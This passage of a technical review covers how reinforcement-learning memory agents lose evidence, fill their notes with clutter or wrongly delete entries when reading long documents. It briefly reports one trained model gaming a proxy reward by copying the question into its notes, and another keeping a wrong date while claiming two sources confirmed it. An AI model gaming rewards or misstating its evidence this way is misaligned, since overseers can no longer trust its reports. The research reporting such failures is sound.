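Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, isolated the effect of order more strictly, though not in agents trained with reinforcement learning. They built a memory twice from the same records about a user, once in the original order and once in reverse. The text of the records, their dates and the model that answered the questions stayed the same. One fixed memory rule they tested groups similar records and keeps only the last to arrive in each group. Another fixed rule keeps the three most recent arrivals.

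In one example, the user had four records, and the question was about making a budget with friends. The grouping rule put all four in one group. In the original order it kept a record about later financial activities, and in reverse order it kept the one about the budget. Reversing the order changed which records survived for all 63 questions.

To find out whether the lost records mattered, Xu and colleagues selected questions where changing the order had removed exactly one supporting record. They then either put that record back or added an unrelated one, keeping the total length the same. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly.

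| Memory given to the model | Grouping rule | Three most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting record present | 87.5% | 94.0% |
| Supporting record lost | 21.0% | 26.9% |
| Lost record restored | 88.1% | 91.7% |
| Unrelated record added instead | 28.0% | 16.7% |

The order of reading alone can therefore determine whether a memory contains the evidence for an answer. The figures cover only the questions for which that evidence was lost (33 for the grouping rule and 36 for the other), so they measure how much damage the loss does but not how often it occurs. The rules also select records without using the question, while MemAgent receives the question at every step and can use it to select what might be relevant. The same method could measure how often a change of order makes a trained agent lose evidence, by running the agent on a document forward and backward and comparing the notes.

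### Searching old notes

ReMemR1, the agent that Shi and colleagues built, can look back at earlier versions of its notes. Whenever it rewrites its memory, it also writes a search query. A program compares this query with every earlier version of the notes and picks the one that contains the largest share of the query's words. The agent then sees that old version together with its current notes and the next chunk:

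m(t+1), q(t+1) = model(Q, c(t), m(t), best match for q(t) among the old notes)

Here Q is the question the agent has to answer, c(t) is the current chunk, m(t) is the current memory, and q(t) is the search query from the previous step. Training combines the reward for the final answer with rewards for individual steps.

The search can bring back a fact that a later rewrite erased, such as the Mumbai headquarters. With 6,400 articles to read, the 7-billion-parameter ReMemR1 scored 80.8% on HotpotQA, the source of the questions in RULER-HQA, compared with 75.8% for MemAgent. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 50.3%, compared with 44.7% for MemAgent. But access to old notes is not enough. When Shi and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter agent search with the original question at every step, instead of writing its own queries, it scored up to 7.9 points lower than MemAgent on HotpotQA.

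The archive contains only what the agent wrote, not the document itself. If the agent never noted a fact, no query can find it.

Shi and colleagues compare the two agents on the question of which film's director died first, *Is There Justice?* or *The Barrier of Flames*. The first chunk gave the dates of Stuart Paton, who died in 1944. The third chunk identified him as the director of *Is There Justice?* and gave the dates of Jack Harvey, who died in 1954. The fourth identified Harvey as the director of *The Barrier of Flames*. Both dates of death were latent evidence when the agents read them.

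MemAgent recorded neither date. At step 4, it identified *The Barrier of Flames* as the older film and noted that Chris Marker, an unrelated French director, had died in 2012. From these two facts, which don't show who died first, it concluded that Harvey had died before Paton, and it gave the wrong film.

ReMemR1 answered correctly, helped by its decision to record Paton's dates at step 1, before Paton seemed to matter. The trace shows that it kept those dates in its current notes at every later step. Shi and colleagues credit the agent's ability to search, but the search returned nothing new about Paton.

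### When searching makes things worse

Ji and colleagues designed a test, Global Reasoning, that contains a lot of latent evidence. They scattered three to ten related facts through essays by Paul Graham. The fact that explains how the others bear on the question always comes late, between 50% and 90% of the way through the document.

In one example, the agent is asked how many magic anomalies a facility in City_A registered. The document repeatedly mentions that a facility in "Sector-X" registered a "Category-B logical paradox", each time with a different code. The agent learns only later that Sector-X is in City_A and that a Category-B logical paradox is a magic anomaly. Similar events at a second facility, outside the city, serve as distractors. To count correctly, the agent must have kept the earlier entries, even though they seemed unrelated to the question when it read them.

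Ji and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter versions of MemAgent and ReMemR1 with the original methods. On this test, MemAgent did better than the model it started from, but ReMemR1 did worse. When they had each agent answer from its notes after every chunk, MemAgent's accuracy rose fairly steadily, while ReMemR1's fluctuated and sometimes stalled or fell after the explanatory fact.

The search probably causes these swings. In the comparison at 7 billion parameters, Ji and colleagues ran the same trained model, ReMemR1, once with its search and once with MemAgent's procedure. Accuracy was steadier without the search.

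An agent that lacks a fact halfway through a document cannot tell whether it erased the fact, has not reached it yet, or will never find it. If it searches its old notes anyway, it may retrieve an incomplete or irrelevant version, which it then mixes into its new notes. In one document with ten matching events, ReMemR1 retrieved notes that listed only a few of them alongside distractors. Its notes later mentioned only one event, and it answered 1. MemAgent, which had no old notes to mix in, answered 10.

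Some of ReMemR1's queries were useless. It often searched for "who's the president of the United States?", the sample query in its instructions. Shi and colleagues report this in one of their own failed cases, and it appears in several of the traces that Ji and colleagues print. Even a good query could fail. In a million-token document, the agent searched for the number of magic anomalies in the right city, but its old notes contained only background text.

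MemAgent also lost latent evidence on this test. In one document, it had to report the value of a setting called sys_timeout, which the log referred to only as "Sector-X". At step 9, it read that Sector-X had changed to 4117 but did not record this, and instead took a value of 300 from unrelated text. At step 11, it learned that Sector-X meant sys_timeout, but it had no record of 4117 and answered 300.

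### Reading the document again

The remedy that Ji and colleagues propose is to go back to the document. Their agent, MemReread, works as follows:

1. It reads the whole document in the same way as MemAgent, with the original question.
2. It checks whether its notes are sufficient to answer. If they aren't, it writes a more specific question about the most important gap.
3. It reads the document again from the beginning with this new question and a separate, empty memory.
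4. It adds the new question and its answer to the main notes, discards the separate memory, and returns to step 2.

The agent can reread up to three times before it answers. Rereading removes the problem of order because the agent now knows what it is looking for. In the Bill Murray case, it could ask for Brian Doyle-Murray's younger brother on the second reading, and the passage it had dismissed at turn 143 would be what it needed. MemReread solved the question about Princess Alexandra this way. It first reread to identify her mother, Grand Duchess Maria Alexandrovna, then reread to find out when the Grand Duchess died.

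The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA for agents with 4 billion parameters. The average covers eight document lengths, with 128 questions at each. MemReread-Flash reduces computation by rereading only the one-eighth of chunks that best match the new question in a keyword search.

| Agent | 8K tokens | 64K | 256K | 1M | Average | Time per question at 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
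| MemAgent | 68.0 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 44 s |
| ReMemR1 | 64.1 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 46.3 | 52 s |
| MemReread | 70.3 | 64.1 | 55.5 | 45.3 | 58.4 | 158 s |
| MemReread-Flash | 69.5 | 53.9 | 51.6 | 42.2 | 53.1 | 59 s |

MemReread's average is 13.8 points above MemAgent's, far more than chance would explain, but it takes three to four times as long. On these questions, it used an average of 2.8 to 2.9 of its three extra readings. Its training discourages unnecessary rereading. If every attempt at a question succeeds, those with fewer rereadings get a higher advantage, and if every attempt fails, those with more rereadings do. On RULER-QA, where the order of the evidence matters less, it reread only 0.17 times per question.

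Part of the gain comes from this training rather than from rereading. When Ji and colleagues added rereading to their trained MemAgent model without further training, the average rose from 44.6% to 52.0%, a little over half of the total gain.

Another experiment helps to explain why rereading works. Ji and colleagues gave the agent four copies of the document in a row with only the original question, instead of letting it write new ones. It scored 54.4%, compared with 47.1% when it read the document once. This is expected if order is the problem, because an agent starting the second copy already has in memory the facts that came too late in the first. Letting the agent write new questions adds another four points.

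But a second reading can also correct mistakes unrelated to latent evidence. One question was where the director of *The Swedish Nightingale* was born. MemAgent first found that the director was Peter Paul Brauer and noted, without a source, that he was born in Germany. It then read that he was born in Elberfeld, but kept the vaguer answer. The facts came in the helpful order, yet MemReread still needed a second reading to get the town. The gain in the table is therefore an upper limit on how much latent evidence hurts these agents' performance, at least among the errors that rereading can fix.

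MemReread's advantage also varies between settings. On HotpotQA, it averaged 53.0%, barely more than ReMemR1's 52.4%, while MemAgent scored 47.5%. At 7 billion parameters, MemReread's lead over ReMemR1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA shrank from 12.1 points to 2.7. InfMem, an agent that searches the original document instead of old notes, did better than MemReread on the longest texts, scoring 49.2% against 45.3% at a million tokens. Searching the document can find facts that the agent never noted, but InfMem needs a context window of more than 40,000 tokens, while MemReread stays below 8,000.

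Larger models also benefit from rereading. Ji and colleagues tried the procedure on several models without memory training, using one rereading and documents of up to 128,000 tokens. Qwen-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, scored 67.0% with MemAgent's procedure and 73.9% with rereading. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model hardly improved, from 39.3% to 40.0%. A small model apparently needs training before it can make good use of a second reading.

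Rereading recovers missing facts, but the agent may still keep an earlier error. Ji and colleagues examined a sample of MemReread's remaining failures and attributed about 90% to misreading a passage and 10% to combining the answers badly. One question was when the composer Burton Lane died. On the first rereading, the agent mistook another man's date of death, 15 May 1977, for Lane's. On the third, it found the correct date, 5 January 1997. Its instructions were to prefer newer findings, but it kept the first date and wrote that two sources had confirmed it.

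Rereading also requires the original text to be available. This is no problem for a document, but an agent that browses websites or talks to a user can reread what it saw only if some program has stored it.

### Changing the order instead

Putting the chunks in a better order before the agent starts may take fewer resources. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested reordering in *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*. They used Chain-of-Agents, a method that calls a language model on each chunk in turn to update a shared summary. Each chunk had 8,000 tokens, and the summary could be just as long.

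A program first measures how similar in meaning each chunk is to every other. It then connects all the chunks in the tree whose links have the greatest total similarity. Reading starts with the chunk most similar to the question and moves outward through the tree, one level at a time, so related chunks tend to be read close together. The method takes its name from Chow and Liu, who showed in 1968 how to find the tree that best approximates the dependencies among a set of variables. Gupta and colleagues use similarity of meaning in place of statistical dependence.

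The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions about books answered correctly. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues also ranked the chunks by their similarity to the question.

| Model | Original order | Ranked by similarity to question | Tree order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.89 | 26.20 | 30.26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.22 | 67.39 | 70.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.84 | 84.33 | 85.07 |

The tree order did best with all three models and on two sets of open-ended questions. The gains are modest. If the test had 134 questions, which would fit GPT-4.1's percentages, that model's improvement was three more correct answers. The result also depends on how the program measures similarity. When it compared the chunks by their words instead of their meaning, GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better with the simple ranking than with the tree.

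These models worked from written prompts and had not been trained with reinforcement learning to keep notes. The experiment shows that order affects what a capable model retains, even with a summary eight times as long as MemAgent's, but not how much a trained agent would gain from reordering. The reversed-evidence test by Shi and colleagues suggests there is room for improvement, since MemAgent did badly when the evidence came in the wrong order. In the Bill Murray case, a tree that began with the chunk about "The Hard Easy" would have introduced Doyle-Murray as the guest star before the agent read about his brother. But the program needs the whole text in advance to build the tree, so it cannot help an agent whose information arrives one message or web page at a time.

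## Why do memories fill with irrelevant and repeated material?

An agent that cannot tell which facts will matter has a reason to save any that might. This can preserve evidence whose relevance becomes clear only later, but in a long document it also fills the memory with irrelevant text. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Memorize and When to Stop*, call the result "memory explosion" and attribute it to memory updates on chunks that contain no evidence.

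### How the notes fill up

A document of 512,000 tokens has about 100 chunks, and only a few of them contain the evidence for a typical question. The agent should leave its memory unchanged after the others. If it instead adds a 40-token note after every second chunk, it fills a 1,024-token memory after about 51 chunks, halfway through the document.

Sheng and colleagues tracked the length of MemAgent's notes as it searched a document of this size for every number attached to a given keyword. A list of numbers takes little space, but the notes quickly grew to the 1,024-token limit.

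Once the memory is full, the agent must delete something to make room for new evidence or write past the limit, where the text breaks off, as it did with the Mumbai headquarters. A full memory may not stop an agent from recording new evidence at first. The untrained model that Li and colleagues tested still did so in long documents, although their measure counts an answer even if it soon disappears from memory, as Mumbai did.

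A full memory also slows every step, because the model has to rewrite it one token at a time. At 1,024 tokens per rewrite, the model writes about 700,000 tokens of notes while reading a document of 3.5 million tokens, and copies most of them from the previous version.

The notes in the published traces contain irrelevant entries, duplicates, and useful facts mixed with unneeded detail. When MemAgent had to find a population figure for the area around a lake in Kansas, its notes included the population of Ruzhou, a city in China. The notes in the Sachin Warrier trace listed the same American pizza chain twice. In the successful *Big Stone Gap* example, MemAgent recorded the two facts it needed about the director, but also the date of the film's premiere and that the director has published a novel a year since 2000.

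Researchers have measured the total length of notes and, in one case, how often an agent updates its notes after reading a chunk that contains no evidence. The second measure is the closest to a count of irrelevant entries. Neither Sheng and colleagues nor the other projects that tried to limit the growth of notes counted duplicate or overlong entries, and the evidence on those consists of individual traces.

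### Does a larger memory help?

Yu and colleagues warn that a larger memory can hold more useful facts but is harder to manage and more likely to contain redundant text. They tested memory limits from 256 to 4,096 tokens on needle tasks and LongBench. Performance was fairly steady across this range, and they considered 1,024 tokens a reasonable compromise.

In the second test, which took the extra space from the chunks, the intermediate sizes and the smaller model showed no consistent gain either. The table shows the average LongBench-QA score and the percentage of correct answers on 512,000-token needle tasks.

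| Memory / chunk, in tokens | LongBench-QA, 14B | LongBench-QA, 7B | Needle tasks, 14B | Needle tasks, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 / 5,000 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 98.18 | 96.62 |
| 2,048 / 3,976 | 49.1 | 47.3 | 97.66 | 94.53 |
| 3,072 / 2,952 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 99.48 | 96.09 |
| 4,096 / 1,928 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 97.92 | 97.14 |

Yu and colleagues don't report how much of the larger memories the agent filled or what it stored in them, so the test doesn't confirm their warning about redundancy.

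### A gate for updating and a gate for stopping

GRU-Mem, the system that Sheng and colleagues built, lets the agent leave its notes alone. The name refers to the gated recurrent unit, an older type of neural network that learns when to update its internal state. For each chunk, the model does the following:

1. It reasons about whether the chunk contains anything useful.
2. It writes "yes" or "no". This is the update gate, U(t).
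3. It writes a candidate version of the notes, n(t).
4. It writes "continue" or "end". This is the exit gate, E(t).

A program then applies the decision:

m(t) = n(t) if U(t) is "yes", and m(t) = m(t−1) if it is "no"

After a "no", the program discards the model's candidate notes and keeps the old ones unchanged, so the chunk can't add clutter or cause an earlier fact to be lost. After an "end", the model answers at once from its current notes.

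In one trace, the agent had to identify a young adult science fantasy series with companion books about enslaved worlds. Its notes were still empty after chunk 65. It read about the *Animorphs* series at chunk 66 and recorded it, then read about a companion book at chunk 74, added that and stopped.

The gate controls whether the agent writes, but not how much. For another question, the agent had to find the 2014 population of the city where a Nazi regiment was formed. It correctly found Strasbourg and its 276,170 inhabitants, but it also copied the city's names in Alsatian and German and the populations of three larger areas around it.

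Training combines four rewards. The outcome reward is the same as MemAgent's. The format reward is 1 if every output in the attempt has the required layout, and 0 otherwise. The other two apply to the gates:

r_update(t) = +1 if the update decision at step t is right, −1 if it is wrong

r_exit = −0.75 if the agent stops before the last piece of evidence, 0 if it stops at the right chunk, −0.5 if it stops later

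A memory update is correct if and only if the chunk contains evidence. Stopping early is worse than stopping late because an agent that stops early lacks information it needs.

The outcome, exit and format rewards apply to the whole attempt, so their sum gives one advantage, A_whole, for all its steps. The update reward applies to a single step. Its advantage, A_step(t), compares the decision with those of the other attempts at the same step. The total is a weighted sum:

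A(t) = α · A_whole + (1 − α) · A_step(t), with α = 0.9

Suppose 16 attempts reach a chunk without evidence, and 12 leave the notes alone while 4 update them. The average update reward is 0.5, so A_step is +0.5 for the 12 and −1.5 for the 4. After weighting, these become +0.05 and −0.15. A successful attempt still gets most of its credit from the answer, but less for the steps where it updated the notes needlessly.

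These rewards depend on labels showing which chunks contain evidence. MemAgent's synthetic documents are easy to label because a program inserts the relevant paragraphs, but ordinary documents and conversations don't come with such labels.

### What happens without the update reward

Sheng and colleagues also trained GRU-Mem with α = 1, which removes only the update reward. The agent still had an update gate and could have learned to use it from the outcome reward, but its accuracy on chunks without evidence fell sharply because it kept choosing to update. Its outputs also grew longer during training than those of the agents with an update reward.

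This is the most direct evidence that rewarding only correct answers doesn't teach an agent to skip unnecessary updates. The likely reason is that skipping a chunk with evidence can make the answer wrong, while an unnecessary update usually leaves it right, so the attempt still gets full credit. Training documents are also about six chunks long, so the notes may be too short for clutter to do much harm.

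The evidence is limited because Sheng and colleagues present these results as training curves and don't report how the version with α = 1 scored on the main tests. They also count a "yes" on an empty chunk as a mistake even if the agent then copies its notes unchanged, though the longer outputs suggest that it did add text.

With α = 0.5, which gives the update reward more weight, the agent recognized chunks containing evidence less reliably than with α = 1. Setting α to 0.9 balanced missed evidence against unnecessary updates and gave steadier results on validation questions than either 0.5 or 1.

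### Mixed results for the gates

The table compares MemAgent with GRU-Mem at two model sizes. Scores are percentages averaged over documents of different lengths, up to 896,000 tokens. In the multi-key tasks, the agent must find one item among others of the same form. In the multi-query task, it must find several items, and in the multi-value task, it must find all the values attached to one keyword. The multi-value task has no result with the exit gate because the agent has to read to the end to know it has found every value.

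| Task | MemAgent, 3B | GRU-Mem, no exit gate, 3B | GRU-Mem, exit gate, 3B | MemAgent, 7B | GRU-Mem, no exit gate, 7B | GRU-Mem, exit gate, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | 63.87 | 69.04 | 65.33 | 76.07 | 75.59 | 76.37 |
| Multi-key, level 2 | 35.05 | 67.08 | 58.15 | 75.78 | 67.52 | 84.15 |
| Multi-key, level 3 | 44.42 | 91.41 | 90.85 | 95.98 | 93.53 | 95.54 |
| Multi-query | 77.26 | 73.91 | 63.84 | 88.37 | 96.43 | 84.12 |
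| Multi-value | 36.27 | 59.46 | – | 81.70 | 95.23 | – |

The smaller model benefited more. Without the exit gate, it beat MemAgent on eight of the ten tasks in the full comparison, and its score on one multi-key task more than doubled. The larger model beat MemAgent on only five of the ten, and its score on the other multi-key task fell by more than eight points.

That fall disappears when the exit gate is on. The two GRU-Mem columns for each size come from the same trained model and differ only in whether it may stop early. On the level 2 multi-key task, the larger model scored 84.15% when it could stop and 67.52% when it had to keep reading. Later chunks evidently spoiled notes that were already good enough, despite the update gate. But stopping early hurt both models on the multi-query task, probably because they sometimes stopped before finding every item.

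The gains for the smaller model may not all come from the gates. GRU-Mem also has the model reason about each chunk before it writes, and Sheng and colleagues didn't test this reasoning without the gates. Li and colleagues left GRU-Mem out of their own comparison because its code was not public.

The effect on speed is clearer. On the multi-value task, the larger GRU-Mem model took an average of 153 seconds per question, compared with 408 for MemAgent. Both read every chunk, so GRU-Mem saved time by writing less. The exit gate saves more time when the evidence comes early. With all the evidence in the first fifth of an 896,000-token text, GRU-Mem took 455 seconds and MemAgent took 1,692, and their scores differed by only three questions out of 128.

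Sheng and colleagues report that the extra rewards made training less stable. To compensate, they had to keep the model's training updates closer to its most recent attempts, and training took longer to converge. They tested only question answering. For summarization, there is no short list of chunks that count as evidence, so it is unclear what the update reward would be based on.

### Screening chunks with a smaller model

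Song, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *MemDuet*, give the decision to a separate model. A small model with 2 billion parameters looks at four chunks at a time, together with the question and the current notes, and marks each chunk "skip" or "update". A larger model with 7 billion parameters checks the chunks marked "update" and accepts each with this probability:

min(1, P_large(update) / P_small(update))

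If the small model gives "update" a probability of 0.8 and the larger model gives it 0.4, the larger model has a 50% chance of accepting the chunk. The larger model uses the first chunk it accepts to rewrite the notes, and the small model then judges the later chunks again using the new notes.

The small model first learns from labeled examples. Each chunk with evidence appears twice in the training data, once with notes that lack the evidence, where the correct choice is "update", and once with notes that already include it, where the correct choice is "skip". From these pairs, the model learns not to add facts that the notes already contain. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers then trains the larger model, and after that both models together.

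When Song and colleagues left out the labeled examples, the small model proposed updates for nearly every chunk, even though it still took part in the joint training. Averaged over three document lengths, the system went from 12.16 times as fast as MemAgent to 2.54 times as fast. It wrote about three times as much text, and its accuracy fell by 3.90 to 5.47 points. As with GRU-Mem, rewarding correct answers didn't teach the model to skip updates.

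But the larger model had no labeled examples either, and the two models together still wrote only about a fifth as much as MemAgent. The larger model must have rejected many of the proposed updates or kept its notes short. An agent may therefore learn some restraint from answers alone when accepting an update is a separate decision.

With the full training, MemDuet scored 75.78% on RULER-HQA documents of 3.5 million tokens and MemAgent scored 71.88%, a difference of five questions. MemDuet was almost 50 times as fast and wrote less than 1% as much text. Nearly all the text that MemAgent writes on such documents is therefore unnecessary to answer as many questions correctly.

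MemDuet's advantage disappears on short texts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 61.72% at 56,000 tokens, compared with 67.19% for MemAgent, though MemDuet scored higher at 224,000 and 896,000. If the small model skips a chunk that contains evidence, the larger model never receives it. When there are few chunks, there is little clutter to avoid, so the risk of losing evidence outweighs the benefit of skipping.

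Commercial models also seem to make many unnecessary updates. Song and colleagues tried the same division of labor on two GPT-5.6 models, without any training. On LongBench v2, a set of realistic long documents, the average time per question fell from 439 seconds to 128 and the cost from $0.60 to $0.24. Accuracy fell slightly, from 61.63% to 61.03%. Part of the saving came from having a cheaper model do most of the reading.

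### Paying the agent to write less

Unlike both of these repairs, a reward for short notes doesn't need evidence labels. *Mem-α: Learning Memory Construction via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a separate project from Mem-π, uses such a reward for a memory bank. Hy-Memory, another trained system, penalizes excess storage instead.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to maintain a short summary, a list of facts and a list of dated events. It adds, updates and deletes entries as it reads, without access to the questions. A search program and a fixed model, Qwen3-32B, then answer questions from the memory bank. The reward for each step has four parts:

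r = r1 + r2 + β · r3 + γ · r4

Here r1 is the score on the questions, r2 is the share of memory operations that run without an error, and r4 is the share that Qwen3-32B judges to be valid. The compression reward, r3, compares the length of the memory with that of the original text:

r3 = 1 − (length of memory) / (length of text)

Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and β, the weight on r3, to only 0.05. A chapter in BookSum, a set of book summaries, has about 15,400 tokens. Reducing its notes from 4,500 tokens to 2,200 raises r3 from 0.71 to 0.86, which adds less than 0.01 to the total reward. This small bonus can still affect training because Mem-α divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the attempts in a group answer equally well, training can reinforce the ones with shorter notes.

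The table shows what happened when Wang and colleagues removed or strengthened the compression reward. In the NLU task, the model reads sentences, each labeled with one of 68 categories, and then answers questions about the categories of new sentences.

| β | Average score | Average memory, tokens | BookSum score | BookSum memory | NLU score | NLU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.630 | 7,900 | 0.183 | 4,500 | 0.629 | 5,400 |
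| 0.05 | 0.642 | 7,900 | 0.187 | 2,200 | 0.658 | 6,500 |
| 0.2 | 0.525 | 4,700 | 0.193 | 3,000 | 0.176 | 800 |
| 0.4 | 0.509 | 3,600 | 0.201 | 1,500 | 0.405 | 1,400 |

Without the reward for keeping memory short, the BookSum notes were twice as long and the score was almost the same, so about half of that text was unnecessary. But the average length across all seven tasks did not change. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the reward, the model also discarded information it needed. The NLU questions depend on the labeled examples, and the score fell sharply when few of them remained in memory.

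The same settings gave similar results on MemoryAgentBench, which uses much longer texts. Without the compression reward, notes on novels took up 41,000 tokens instead of 19,000 and led to slightly worse summaries. But in a test on long conversations, the notes were shorter without the reward, at 47,000 tokens instead of 127,000, and the score was lower.

These comparisons are noisy. The NLU score was worse at β = 0.2 than at 0.4, which suggests that chance differences between training runs strongly affect the results. In another run, Wang and colleagues kept β at 0.05 but removed r4, and the BookSum notes grew to 4,900 tokens. The shorter notes were therefore not due to the compression reward alone.

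Length is also a poor measure of clutter. Before training, the same model scored 0.389 with a memory that averaged 3,900 tokens. It had recorded too little, so training raised the score to 0.642 while doubling the memory's length.

Repetition also occurs in models that were not trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1-mini, which had no training in this task, split one conversation about buying a condo into several entries with the same timestamp and left out everything the assistant had said. The trained model covered both sides of the conversation in a single entry.

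### Rewarding notes that support the answer

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, try to reward useful notes instead of short ones. They point out that two attempts with the same correct answer get the same outcome reward, even if one has clean notes and the other has the same evidence buried in distracting text. To tell them apart, they measure how much the notes raise the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y:

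gain = [log P(y | question, notes) − log P(y | question)] / (number of tokens in y)

Suppose the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.1 without notes. The gain is 2.08 if clean notes raise the probability to 0.8, but 1.61 if cluttered notes raise it only to 0.5. Han and colleagues add a small bonus or penalty to the reward of each successful attempt, based on how its gain compares with those of the other successful attempts in its group. They don't adjust the rewards of failed attempts. When they also applied the gain to failed attempts, training collapsed partway through.

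Han and colleagues tested the method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 512 training examples. Compared with the outcome reward alone, it raised the score from 10.0% to 12.8% on LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, and from 34.7% to 36.8% on a synthetic question-answering test. The gains are small, and they don't report whether the notes became shorter or less repetitive. The reward discourages only clutter that makes the answer less likely, so the agent isn't penalized for harmless excess text.

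A variant of this reward also led to repetition. Han and colleagues replaced the answer in the formula with the question, reasoning that useful notes should relate to what the user asked. The model soon learned to copy the question into its notes, which makes the question easy to predict but does not help answer it. It scored 26.2% on the synthetic test, well below the score with the outcome reward alone.

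## When do agents wrongly delete or replace entries in a memory bank?

An agent with a memory bank can delete clutter and correct one entry without rewriting the rest, but either operation can also destroy information. A mistaken DELETE removes an entry that is still true and useful. A mistaken UPDATE replaces an old fact with a new one when the bank should have kept both, and it is harder to notice because an entry with the same identifier remains.

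Memory-R1's instructions tell the manager to update an entry when new information on the same subject is "totally different", and to delete an entry that the new information contradicts. The manager could therefore replace or delete a correct entry, because two facts can look different, or even contradictory, and both be true.

### Two dogs

Yan and colleagues give an example from a LoCoMo conversation in which Andrew had adopted a dog from a shelter and named him Buddy. The bank contained one entry about the adoption and another about Andrew's walks with Buddy. In a later session, Andrew told his friend Audrey that he had named his new puppy Scout. The table shows what each operation could do with this fact.

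| Operation | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|
| ADD | Buddy and Scout have separate entries; the Answer Agent must find both to count the dogs |
| UPDATE that combines the facts | One entry names both dogs |
| UPDATE that replaces the old fact | The entry names only Scout |
| DELETE | An entry about Buddy disappears; Scout appears only if the manager also uses ADD |
| NOOP | The entries about Buddy stay, but the bank has no record of Scout |

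The untrained manager deleted both entries about Buddy and added one about Scout, so the bank listed only one dog for Andrew. Yan and colleagues think it treated the two names as a contradiction. The trained manager used a single UPDATE to record that Andrew had adopted Buddy and later another dog named Scout.

The trained manager's combined entry still leaves out a detail that the untrained manager recorded, Andrew's remark that the name Scout suited the puppy's adventurous spirit.

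Even a correct DELETE can leave the memory bank incomplete. In the cheese pizza example from Memory-R1's instructions, the manager removes the old preference but doesn't record the new dislike.

### What trained managers get wrong

Yan and colleagues describe a second case, about a woman named Joanna who likes turtles but is allergic to them. When she mentioned that she was also allergic to cockroaches, the untrained manager deleted three entries that recorded her allergy to most reptiles and furry animals, her fondness for turtles, and her belief that having pets must be wonderful. It added only that she was allergic to turtles and cockroaches.

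The trained manager updated the first two entries and left the third unchanged. Yan and colleagues present this as a success, and the manager did avoid the serious losses. However, its first update dropped a remark that Joanna finds other ways to be happy, and it listed cockroaches among the reptiles. The trained manager's errors in these two cases were small and came from UPDATE, not DELETE.

Untrained managers can also make the opposite mistake and keep an entry they should replace. In *UNI-MEM*, Xia, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to maintain a memory bank and search it. In one of their examples, the bank wrongly recorded that a woman named Jolene was married. After she corrected this, the untrained model added a new entry but left the false one in place, while the trained model searched for the false entry and updated it.

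There is much less evidence on wrong deletion than on overwrite memory. The case studies and ablations for Memory-R1 and UNI-MEM don't measure how often a trained manager deletes or replaces something it should have kept. Their gains in answer accuracy don't show whether training reduced these errors, because accuracy can also improve when the manager records more facts or words them more clearly.

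*Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) tested Memory-R1's design with GPT-4.1-mini, which followed written instructions and had no reinforcement learning for this task. The bank returned suitable entries for 66.9% of 516 questions that depend on telling current facts from outdated ones. This result doesn't measure how Memory-R1's trained manager behaves or how often the prompted model deleted an entry by mistake.

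The closest thing to a measurement of wrong deletions and replacements after training is a score for updates. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaMem*, trained managers that can add and update entries but cannot delete them. They tested the managers on HaluMem, which measures how well a system extracts facts from conversations and keeps them up to date. Reinforcement learning raised the updating score from 25.40 to 38.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 31.77 to 41.54 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so updating remained a weak point. These scores don't distinguish updates that the manager failed to make from updates that destroyed a valid fact.

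In *Fine-Mem*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a memory manager that can insert, update, delete or skip. When they raised the weight on a reward for short notes from 0.05 to 0.2, the manager's score on the fact-finding questions in MemoryAgentBench fell from 0.677 to 0.581. They warn that a stronger reward for compression risks discarding crucial information. But the manager may never have recorded that information, and its notes on this benchmark grew slightly, from 148,000 to 151,000 tokens.

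### Which step gets the blame?

Memory-R1 rewards its memory manager only for correct answers, and each training example includes only the questions linked to one turn of a conversation. If an entry matters only for a question linked to another turn, deleting it does not lower the manager's reward.

Fine-Mem and UNI-MEM are both designed to trace answers back to the steps responsible for them. But when a deletion is harmful, their formulas assign most of the blame to the step that recorded the fact, not the step that deleted it.

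In Fine-Mem, the part of the reward based on final answers is:

r(t) = (1 − β) · R / T + β · N(t)

Here R is the average score on the questions, T is the number of steps, and β is 0.5. N(t) is step t's share of the credit for correct answers, based on which entries the answering model retrieved and which steps wrote them.

Suppose there are ten steps and five questions, and one answer depends on a single entry that the manager wrote at step 3. If the manager deletes the entry at step 8, R falls by 0.2. Every step loses 0.01 from the first part of the formula. Step 3 also loses 0.10 from the second part, because the answering model can no longer retrieve the entry. Step 3, which correctly recorded the fact, therefore loses 0.11 in total, while step 8, which deleted it, loses only 0.01.

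Xia and colleagues address later changes more directly, using a program that tracks each piece of evidence through every update and deletion during training. If the manager creates an entry at event 5, updates it at event 12 and deletes it at event 20, all three events share the score for the related question. The score is 1 if a fixed model can answer the question from what remains of the evidence, and 0 otherwise.

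This still doesn't penalize a harmful deletion relative to leaving the entry alone. The program adds up each event's scores and compares the total with the same event's totals in other attempts. Suppose one attempt deletes a needed entry at event 20. Event 20 gets 0 from a question that needs the entry, the same as if the manager had left the entry untouched. Event 5, which recorded the fact, gets 0 instead of 1. However, a harmful deletion does score lower than an update that keeps the answer available.

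In the ablation, following later changes raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 80.72% to 80.99% without initial training on examples, and from 88.06% to 88.80% with it. The percentages imply 1,089 test questions, so the gains are three and eight more correct answers. Xia and colleagues don't report whether the manager made fewer wrong deletions.

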